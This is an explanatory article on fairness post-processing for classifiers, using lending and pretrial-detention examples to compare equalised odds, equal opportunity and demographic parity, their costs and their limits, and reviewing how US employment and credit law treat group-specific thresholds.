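# Fairness post-processing with decision thresholds: equalised odds, reject-option classification and their limits

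## Scores, thresholds and error rates

Fairness post-processing methods leave a trained model unchanged but adjust how its output is turned into yes-or-no decisions, so that a chosen rate, usually an error rate, is the same for different groups of people. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts all use such models, and the methods address the concern that a model's mistakes may affect one group more than another. In a well-known case, the news organisation ProPublica examined a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will offend again. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, recount that ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to commit a crime, African-Americans had received higher risk estimates on average than white defendants.

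The idea of correcting such gaps afterwards is fairly old. In educational testing, Robert Thorndike proposed a post-processing step in 1971 to bring the share of people accepted in each group into line with the share who succeed (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan 2023, *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness). The three methods now considered classic date from 2012 to 2017. None of them guarantees equal error rates at every cut-off on the model's output. Two set the correction for particular cut-offs, so gaps between the groups can reappear if those cut-offs later move. The third equalises an average of the model's numerical estimates without using a cut-off, so the error rates of the actual decisions can still differ at whatever cut-off the user picks.

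### A lending example

A bank's model gives each loan applicant a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher estimated chance of repayment. The bank picks a decision threshold and lends to everyone whose score is above it. It later learns each borrower's outcome, either repayment or default.

A lender's threshold depends on how much it gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, simulates a bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. The bank breaks even on an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, so its threshold should be 0.7 if each score equals the applicant's probability of repaying. A bank whose gain and loss are equal would use 0.5, which is the starting point here.

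The table shows invented counts for 200 past applicants, 100 from each of two groups. Suppose the bank lent to all of them during a trial period, so it knows how every loan ended.

| Score | Group 1 repaid | Group 1 defaulted | Group 2 repaid | Group 2 defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

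Repayment is the positive outcome throughout. Barocas and colleagues warn that people who predict defaults often make default the "positive" class, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives.

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the positive outcome, which is 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. With the threshold at 0.5, the bank approves 65 people in group 1, of whom 48 repay and 17 default. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the positive outcome who get a yes, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with the negative outcome who get a yes, here 17 of 40, or 42.5%. In group 2 the bank approves 30 people, of whom 20 repay and 10 default, so the TPR is 20 of 40, or 50%, and the FPR is 10 of 60, or about 17%. The bank therefore refuses half of the creditworthy people in group 2, compared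 with a fifth of those in group 1.

A pair of FPR and TPR is an operating point. Each threshold produces one for each group:

| Threshold | Group 1 FPR | Group 1 TPR | Group 2 FPR | Group 2 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22.5% | 60% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 80% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 80% |

A group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots its TPR on the vertical axis against its FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold varies. Refusing everyone gives the point (0, 0), and approving everyone gives (1, 1). The curve climbs steeply towards the top left corner when the score separates good and bad borrowers well, and runs along the diagonal when the score is no better than a coin toss.

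Calibration is a property of the score itself and doesn't depend on a threshold. A score is calibrated if, among the people who receive the score p, a share p has the positive outcome. In the example that Pleiss and colleagues give, 60 out of 100 people with a score of 0.6 should have the positive outcome. The scores in the table are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of repayment in either group. The error rates still differ because group 2 has lower scores, with 70 of its members scoring 0.4 or less, compared with 35 in group 1. A gap in error rates therefore doesn't prove that the score overstates or understates either group's chance of repayment.

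Barocas and colleagues trained a model with no fairness step to predict income from US census data, and found it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. They also examined credit scores for 174,047 Americans. Repayment at a given score was reasonably similar across racial groups, but the thresholds that maximised a lender's profit gave the Asian group twice the TPR of the Black group.

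### Three fairness criteria

Here, A is a person's group, Y is the outcome (1 if the loan is repaid) and Ŷ is the decision (1 if the loan is approved). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) is the share of group 1 that is approved.

Demographic parity asks for equal shares of yes decisions in every group, whatever the outcomes turn out to be:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

At the common threshold of 0.5 the two sides are 65% and 30%, so the criterion fails by a wide margin.

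The other two criteria come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and both take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity compares only people who have the positive outcome and asks for equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

Here that means 80% against 50%. Equalised odds makes the same demand and adds equal false positive rates:

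P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The rates to compare for the second half of that condition are 42.5% and 16.7%. On the ROC plot, equal opportunity requires the groups' points to be at the same height, while equalised odds requires them to coincide.

If the bank lowers the threshold for group 2 to 0.3 and leaves group 1 at 0.5, group 2's TPR rises to 80% and equal opportunity holds exactly. Equalised odds still fails, though not by much, since the false positive rates are now 42.5% and 46.7%. Demographic parity also fails, with 65% approved in one group and 60% in the other. A rule that meets equalised odds always meets equal opportunity, but no other such implication holds among the three measures, so anyone who calls a decision rule "fair" has to say by which measure.

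All of these describe decisions made at a particular threshold. Vummintala, Das and Gujar state this formally in *FROC*, noting that demographic parity and equalised odds, as researchers usually define them, apply to a single threshold on the score. A bank that meets either criterion this year may no longer meet it if a change in lending policy moves the threshold.

Barocas and colleagues call demographic parity "independence" and equalised odds "separation", and extend both criteria to scores as well as decisions. Their third criterion, "sufficiency", is very nearly the same as calibration within each group.

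### What post-processing has to work with

Fairness methods can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting it or by transforming the features until they carry no information about group membership. In-processing changes the training, usually by adding a fairness constraint or penalty to the training objective. Post-processing adjusts the model's outputs without changing the data or the training. It is the least studied of the three. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that counted 212 publications on in-processing, 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing.

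Intervening during training can give the most accurate fair model, according to Barocas and colleagues, because it optimises accuracy and fairness together. But it requires the raw data and control of the training pipeline, and many organisations that use a model have neither. A bank that buys its credit scores from an outside firm can still choose its thresholds. Even a model's owner may find retraining impractical because of governance, cost or delay. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes these constraints as increasingly common, both with generative AI and with models already used in credit, hiring and healthcare.

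Hardt and colleagues define a derived predictor as a decision rule that uses only the model's output, the person's group and, if necessary, a random draw. It makes no further use of income, job history or the other inputs to the score. Setting up the rule requires a sample of cases with the model's output, group and true outcome. These should preferably be held-out cases, which were not used in training, because a model tends to perform better on the cases it learned from. Applying the rule still requires the person's group, but not the outcome, which would not be known yet.

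A model may output a score or only a yes or no, and this affects which error rates are achievable. Suppose the bank in the example had kept only its decisions at the 0.5 threshold. It would have just eight counts, four for each group, showing how many approved and refused applicants repaid or defaulted. Group 2 would have 70 refused applicants, and the bank could not distinguish those who scored 0.4 from those who scored 0.2. To raise that group's TPR to 80%, it would have to approve 42 of the 70 at random, which on average would raise the FPR to 66.7%. With the scores, it reached the same TPR at an FPR of 46.7%.

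The three classic methods use scores, thresholds and error rates differently. Hardt and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each group, or choose randomly between two thresholds within a group, so that the groups share a TPR or a whole operating point with as few errors as possible. Reject-option classification, which Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang introduced in 2012, overrides the model only in a critical region, a band of scores around the threshold. In that band, as Weerts explains in *Post-processing Algorithms*, members of the group with the lower base rate get a yes and members of the other group get a no. Pleiss and colleagues take the group with the lower error rate and replace the scores of a random share of its members with the group's base rate. This equalises one error rate, or one weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates, and keeps the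 scores calibrated. They measure these error rates by averaging scores instead of applying a threshold. The false positive rate, for instance, is the average score of people with the negative outcome.

### Two senses of "discrete"

Descriptions of these methods often mention a discrete space, and the phrase can refer to two separate things.

Some post-processing methods act on the classifier's decisions. Each decision is 0 or 1, so these methods can only correct it by changing some zeros to ones or some ones to zeros. The clearest example is IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), the equalised-odds program in the company's open-source fairness toolkit AIF360. Without using scores, it computes two probabilities for each of two groups from the true and predicted labels: the chance that a predicted 1 stays 1, and the chance that a predicted 0 becomes 1. It then flips predicted labels at random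 according to those probabilities. The method of Pleiss and colleagues is a partial exception because it changes scores, but the AIF360 version then converts the changed scores into labels, by default at a threshold of 0.5.

The other is the list of rules from which the software chooses. A threshold could be any number, but on a given sample most choices are equivalent. In the example, 0.45 and 0.55 produce the same 200 decisions. According to the user guide of Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, a sample with m different scores allows m + 1 different thresholds. Four scores therefore allow five thresholds, and two groups with four scores each allow 25 pairs of thresholds. Fairlearn generates all the possible thresholds, then searches for the best combination along a grid of values for the rate to be equalised. The default grid size is 1,000.

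Other programs fix the list of candidate thresholds in advance. By default, the reject-option tool in AIF360 tries 100 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and 50 widths of the critical region for each, 5,000 rules in all. Scores can bunch together, so a coarse list can miss distinctions that affect many people. In a worked example on hospital readmissions, Fairlearn produces two thresholds for women, at about 0.096 and 0.110, and only two of 100 evenly spaced candidates would fall between them.

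The underlying theory has neither restriction. Hardt and colleagues let the score and the threshold take any value between 0 and 1, and they also allow a threshold drawn at random from two values. People who score above both values get a positive prediction, people below both get a negative one, and those in between get a positive one with a set probability. In the Fairlearn example, a woman whose score falls between 0.096 and 0.110 has a 37% chance of a positive prediction.

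When scores take only a few values, a lottery can produce approval rates that thresholds alone cannot. In the lending example, no pair of thresholds gives demographic parity, short of approving everyone or no one, because group 1 can have only 45, 65 or 90 approvals and group 2 only 10, 30 or 60. But the bank can approve everyone in group 2 with a score above 0.3 and draw lots among the 40 people at 0.2, approving one in eight. The five extra approvals bring both groups to 65, but the other 35 people are refused a loan despite having the same score and belonging to the same group as the five who get one.

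## Choosing which error rate to equalise and what errors cost

Anyone adjusting a model's decisions for fairness has to decide what each kind of error costs and which error rate to equalise across groups. The error costs determine the best threshold without a fairness requirement. The choice of error rate determines how far each group's threshold then has to move and how much this raises the total cost of errors.

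### From error costs to a threshold

Suppose a calibrated score gives an applicant a probability p of repaying. If the bank lends and the applicant defaults, the bank has made a false positive, at a cost of a. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, it has made a false negative and missed a profit of b. The expected cost of lending is (1 − p) × a, and the expected cost of refusing is p × b. Lending is the better choice when the second figure exceeds the first, which happens when

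p > a / (a + b)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. With a loss of $700 and a missed profit of $300, the formula gives the earlier threshold of 0.7. It can also be used to find the cost ratio from a known threshold. The lender that Hardt and colleagues studied makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a false positive must cost it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a false negative.

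*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a more general version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The numerator is the value of a true negative plus the cost of a false positive, and the denominator adds the value of a true positive and the cost of a false negative to that sum. This makes it easy to count the same money twice. If the bank enters its $300 both as the gain from a good loan and as the loss from refusing one, the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.54.

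The same reasoning applies where no money is involved. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) considers a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch. The juror should acquit him of a crime but hold him liable in a civil suit, because the two courts weigh errors differently. If, as Blackstone held, it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, then a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. Civil courts treat the two errors as roughly equal, so their threshold is 50%.

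The formula assumes that errors cost the same for everyone and that the score really is a probability. It also does not specify whose costs to count. A bank that considers only its own costs will count the $300 it misses when it refuses a good borrower, but not what the refusal costs the borrower, so its best threshold may be too high for society as a whole.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues compared fairness criteria on 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003. TransRisk is a credit score from the agency TransUnion that runs from 300 to 850 and is based on a FICO model. The data come from a Federal Reserve report to Congress and cover four racial groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. According to *Demo*, a walk-through of the same data in the open-source toolkit Responsibly, race was self-reported and the data contain totals for each score and group, with no individual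 records.

A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and at that score 82% of people did not default. The risk of default on a single new loan was much lower, about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because the higher rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see. Their profit figures are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for estimating what a real lender would lose.

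They worked out the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group's threshold is the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
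| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule lost a little profit because the risk at a given score differs slightly between groups. Like the maximum-profit rule, it made loans much harder to get for black non-defaulters than for others, and demographic parity reversed this. The thresholds for equal opportunity and the average thresholds for equalised odds lay between these extremes.

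Profit was 7.2% below the maximum under equal opportunity and 19.8% below it under equalised odds. The difference arises because the score predicts default better for some groups than for others, and best for white people. In the lending example, equal opportunity at a TPR of 80% left the FPR at 42.5% for group 1 and 46.7% for group 2. Equalised odds at that TPR would require the bank to raise group 1's FPR to 46.7%, so it would lend to more of group 1's defaulters without reaching any more of its good borrowers. In effect, the bank has to classify every group as badly as the one it predicts worst. In the credit data, equalised odds also made lending more cautious, so non-defaulters in all groups found it slightly harder to get loans.

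Hardt and colleagues see some merit in this cost. Under a profit-maximising rule, a lender may not bother to learn how to assess a small group, and creditworthy members of that group are then refused loans. Equal opportunity moves the "burden of uncertainty" to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data. Equalised odds gives the lender a stronger incentive to do so, because poor predictions for one group, however small, worsen decisions for everybody. The argument works only if better data exist and the lender can get them.

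### The case for a single threshold

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) object to equalising error rates at all. Their example is deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Here the positive outcome is a violent crime and a "yes" means detention, so a false positive is a defendant who is detained but would not have committed a violent crime if released.

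Let p be a defendant's probability of committing a violent crime, and let c be the harm of detaining someone, on a scale where preventing one violent crime is worth 1. Detaining a defendant has an expected net benefit of p − c. The total net benefit is highest if the court detains everyone with p above c and releases everyone else, whatever their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule still uses thresholds, but generally different ones for each group. The court then releases some defendants while detaining less dangerous ones from another group.

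In the lending example, a bank with a threshold of 0.7 approves only people who score 0.8 and earns $5,500, with a TPR of 60% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The most profitable way to equalise the two rates is to set both at 50%. The bank then approves everyone in group 2 who scores 0.6 or more, and five in six of the group 1 applicants who score 0.8, chosen by lot. Its profit halves to $2,750, and it refuses some group 1 applicants with an 80% chance of repaying while lending to group 2 applicants with a 60% chance.

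Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how equalising rates would affect violent crime, using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict violent reoffending and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Compared with a single threshold, equal detention rates led to an estimated 9% more violent crime by released defendants, and equal false positive rates led to 7% more. About one in six or seven people detained under these rules would have been released under the single threshold. But the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and only 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

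Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that such gaps are weak evidence of whether the rule treats people equally. Error rates differ under a single threshold when risk is distributed differently in each group, as in the lending example, and this can happen even if the base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a 30% risk, while in another group half have a 10% risk and half a 50% risk. With a threshold of 40%, the court detains nobody in the first group and half of the second, so the false positive rates are 0% and 36%.

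Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, but whether the threshold is fair depends on how the rule treats people close to it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example of police searching drivers from a "red" and a "blue" group. The share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find something both suggest bias against the red group. But police could produce the same figures by searching blue drivers when they think the chance of guilt is at least 25%, and red drivers only when it is at least 30%, which is bias against the blue group.

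Holding everyone to the same level of risk can require different score thresholds for different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that in Broward County, women who scored seven on COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica examined, reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A court that detained everyone who scored above six would jail women while releasing men who were just as risky. In the credit study, the maximum-profit rule is the one that holds everyone to the same level of risk, and it uses a different score threshold for each group.

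The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, extends the criticism by arguing that the common fairness definitions typically lead to Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that another policy would serve all of the decision-maker's goals better. The 2018 version accepts several reasons for departing from a single threshold. Errors may have worse consequences in one group than in another, the decision-maker may want to avoid risk, or there may be too little money to lend to everyone who qualifies. The value of a decision about one person may also depend on decisions about others, as when a university wants a diverse class.

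### Replies to the single-threshold argument

Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves show that a calibrated score with a single threshold can still discriminate. In their example, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. A dishonest official uses prior arrests to assign black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and assigns them all a risk of 20%. The score is calibrated in both groups, yet with a threshold of 30% the official jails high-risk black defendants and no white defendants. The same could happen through carelessness, or because the available data describe one group better than the other. A single threshold therefore holds both groups to the same standard only if the score uses the relevant information about each group similarly well. Corbett-Davies and colleagues favour inspecting the model and improving its data,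 which post-processing cannot do.

Hellman replies that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe, while the fairness of a decision also depends on who bears its errors. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the lending example at a threshold of 0.5, the bank makes 17 false positives and 12 false negatives in group 1, against 10 and 20 in group 2, so its mistakes tend to favour applicants in group 1 and hurt those in group 2. Hellman claims only that such a gap gives good reason to suspect unfairness, not that it is itself unfair. This justifies investigating the gap, but most post-processing methods need a stronger claim to justify forcing the rates to be equal.

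Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the measured cost in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They trained a series of models on the COMPAS data and compared the most accurate with one that gave black and non-black people nearly equal chances of a low-risk label. Measured accuracy fell by 31% for black people and by 4.5% for everyone else. According to the records, the number of people labelled low risk who reoffended rose from 231 to 421, and the number labelled high risk who did not reoffend fell from 90 to 3.

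This appears to support the critics, since a court relying on the fairer model would release 190 more people who reoffended. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that the records show arrests, and that police arrest black people more readily, so some of the apparent errors may come from flaws in the records. They also cite research finding that there are almost always several equally accurate models for the same task, some with smaller disparities. If so, the extra errors from adjusting one model may overstate how many fairness requires. But that supports looking for another model, whereas post-processing adjusts the decisions of an existing one.

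Neither side can settle the matter with these data, because nobody has a reliable record of who committed crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used violent crime as their outcome. They acknowledge the problem but think it is smaller for violent crime, because the racial make-up of arrests for it matches victims' reports and people's own accounts of offending. The cost-of-fairness estimates are therefore more credible for violent crime than for minor offences, where arrests depend more on where the police patrol.

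### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Every true or false positive rate depends on the recorded outcomes, or labels. Suppose the bank's records wrongly list 10 of the 20 creditworthy people refused in group 2 as defaulters. At a threshold of 0.5, the group's measured TPR rises from 50% to 67%, although the bank has approved the same people. Most of the gap with group 1 seems to disappear, so a bank that equalised the measured rates would correct far too little.

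The same mistake moves the measured FPR much less, from 16.7% to 14.3%. This fits a 2022 finding by Liao and Naghizadeh that equalised odds and equal false positive rates withstand biased labels better than equal true positive rates or demographic parity. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on hiring software, cites this finding in its advice on metrics. It isn't a general guarantee, since a different pattern of mistakes could distort the FPR more. Biased labels can affect demographic parity because a bank uses outcomes to choose the most profitable of the many rules with equal approval rates, even though it doesn't need outcomes to check that the rates are equal.

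Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai of US mortgage applications from 2019. Its model learned from lenders' past decisions to approve or refuse applicants. A fairness constraint raised the number of approved black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and the overall false positive rate by 362%. But a false positive in these data is an applicant whom the model approved and a lender had turned down, and many of these applicants might have repaid. The increase shows how far the new rule departs from past practice, but it is a poor measure of losses from default. Hardt and colleagues advise choosing a reliable outcome before applying their method.

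### Two situations that look the same in the data

Even perfect labels can leave it unclear whether an adjustment is justified. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations with very different causes.

In Scenario I, group membership is correlated with the outcome, and the bank has a feature that depends on the outcome alone, such as an applicant's financial activity. A score based on this feature satisfies equalised odds. The bank can predict better by adding group membership, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, but it would then lower some applicants' scores because of their group.

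In Scenario II, group membership affects wealth, and wealth alone determines whether people repay. The best score is therefore wealth, which many people would consider a legitimate basis for a loan. That score violates equalised odds, and correcting this means adjusting the score by group, much like affirmative action.

Hardt and colleagues then choose numbers that make the two scenarios statistically identical. They code both the group A and the outcome Y as +1 or −1, make the groups equal in size, and set the chance of Y = +1 to 88% in one group and 12% in the other. In Scenario I, the feature is Y plus standard normal noise. The best score is A plus the feature, and the best score that satisfies equalised odds is the feature alone. In Scenario II, wealth has the distribution that A plus the feature had in Scenario I, and repayment (Y) depends on wealth as it did on that sum. The best score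 is wealth, and the best score that satisfies equalised odds is wealth minus A. The joint distribution of group, outcome and both scores is therefore the same in the two scenarios.

Therefore, no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two cases. The best score must pass such a test in both cases or fail it in both, even though it penalises group membership in one and reflects only wealth in the other. Knowing the features as well doesn't help without also knowing what they mean and what causes what. This is a serious limit on equalised odds, demographic parity, calibration and every other criterion of this kind. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation of equalised odds should prompt further investigation, and that neither meeting nor failing the criterion proves anything about fairness.

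### Rules that harm the group they favour

A fairness rule can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model how loans affect borrowers' credit scores. In their simulation, a score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

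The effect on a group is the average of these changes over all its members, counting zero for anyone the bank refuses. As the bank lends to more of the group, starting with the safest applicants, the average rises, levels off and then falls. Eventually it drops below zero, and by this measure the group would have been better off with no loans. Liu and colleagues call this active harm, and they use relative harm for cases where a group does worse than it would under the bank's profit-maximising rule.

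In the lending example, a loan raises the expected credit score by 30 points for someone with a score of 0.8 and lowers it by 15 for someone with 0.6. At the threshold of 0.7, the bank lends to ten people in group 2, and the group's average credit score rises by 3 points. The equal-opportunity rule described above also lends to the 20 people at 0.6, which reduces the average gain to zero. Twelve of the 20 repay and benefit, but the eight who default lose more in total than the twelve gain.

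The same fairness criterion can help or harm a group depending on the ratio of error costs. Liu and colleagues applied the model to the black and white borrowers in the 2003 credit data. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and its effect was close to that of maximising profit. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that no rule caused active harm.

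Their theory shows that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. The danger of lending too much is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the larger group then mostly determines the common rate. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group when that group has a lower approval rate but a higher TPR, for instance because a few members are almost certain to repay and the rest are very unlikely to.

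These results depend on strong assumptions. The model covers a single round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless, and the gain of 75 points and loss of 150 are assumed rather than estimated. Errors in the score can also lead the bank to systematically underestimate a group's ability to repay. The bank then lends that group too little, and a fairness criterion is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues suggest that lenders who can predict the effects of their loans could instead choose the threshold that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit, without matching the other group's rates.

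### Matching the criterion to the decision

The choice of criterion depends first on which error does the harm. Equal opportunity suits decisions where the main harm is refusing someone who should be accepted, provided the outcome records are trustworthy. It ignores false positives, which matter in lending if default leaves borrowers worse off. Equalised odds covers both errors, but it sacrifices more accuracy and usually requires deciding some cases at random. In pretrial detention, the harmful decision is the positive one, to detain, so the counterpart of equal opportunity is an equal false positive rate. Demographic parity is easiest to defend where the labels mostly record past discrimination, although it can lead to over-lending of the kind that Liu and colleagues describe. All of these criteria generally require different thresholds for different groups, which the law may forbid.

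Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, argue that statistical criteria cannot settle which error rate to equalise, because these criteria don't specify whose errors matter or how much harm a mistake does. They also question the usual assumption that base rates are fixed, since people may change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. For example, people may comply with a regulation when compliance is more likely to benefit them.

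The proposed design first equalises the error rates by post-processing. It then changes the stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit, separately for each group until both groups behave alike. Their base rates are then equal, so equal error rates no longer conflict with predictive parity, the requirement that a positive decision be equally reliable in every group. However, two people who receive the same decision may face different consequences because of their group. A bank, for example, might have to charge two equally risky borrowers different penalties for the same late payment. The result is mathematical and assumes that the institution knows how each group will respond to incentives.

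## Whether group membership may be used when deciding

Suppose the bank adopts the equal-opportunity rule from the lending example, with a threshold of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2. An applicant with a score of 0.4 gets a loan in group 2 but not in group 1. All three classic methods treat some people with the same score differently because of their group, and the bank has to know an applicant's group before deciding. US and European law restrict both the unequal treatment and the use of group information.

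An organisation can use group data in three ways. It can test a model after the fact by comparing error rates between groups. It can choose between several models by comparing their gaps between groups, and apply the chosen one to everyone in the same way. Or it can decide individual cases using the person's group as an input, as the classic methods do. The legal risk generally rises in that order, and a ban on using group membership to decide cases doesn't imply a ban on using it to test models.

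### Employment in the United States

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, either openly or by using a stand-in for that characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, covers both. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

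Congress also added a rule in 1991 that comes close to describing post-processing. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) quotes the rule, which forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests, adjust the scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Hardt and colleagues use different cutoffs, Pleiss and colleagues adjust scores, and reject-option classification alters results. Good intentions are no defence, so in the article's example, a city that weights the parts of an exam differently by race violates Title VII even if it wants a more diverse workforce or hopes to avoid a disparate-impact claim. An employer might argue that a model which ranks CVs isn't a "test", but the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

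A disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes a gap. The employer then shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. This third step gives employers a reason to compare models before they adopt one.

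The federal government has been moving away from this kind of liability. Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, opposed it, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. In the Office's view, the statute reaches only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests meet this standard. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and the 1991 statute remains in force,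 so workers can still sue.

The opinion also affects the choice between models. The Office considers even a race-neutral measure to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On this view, an employer who picks one of two equally accurate models because it selects more black applicants is discriminating against the other applicants. The Office relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. But New Haven acted after people had taken the exam. An employer who compares models before using any of them takes no result away from anyone, so *Ricci* doesn't clearly settle that case.

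Using group membership to test a tool is legally safer because testing changes nobody's result. Many employers check their tools against the "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that the rule is not a legal test of discrimination. They also consider it crude because it often flags practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do. In the lending example, the ratio of approval rates is 30 to 65, or 46%, at the shared threshold of 0.5. Under the equal-opportunity rule, it is 60 to 65, or 92%. A hiring tool adjusted this way would easily pass the four-fifths check but break the statutory ban on different cutoffs.

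The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines that may soon be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. Setting a lower threshold for one racial group is disparate treatment of applicants from the others. Lenders could, however, openly consider group membership in one case, special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

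In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a special purpose programme. The Bureau also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Its page *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* summarises the changes. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to reduce a gap in approvals, and fewer legal ways to do so with group-specific thresholds.

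The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and faces challenges in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a lawsuit on 29 October, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. His organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs. Its legal guide, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, mentions a separate case in the District of Columbia that also seeks to overturn the rule.

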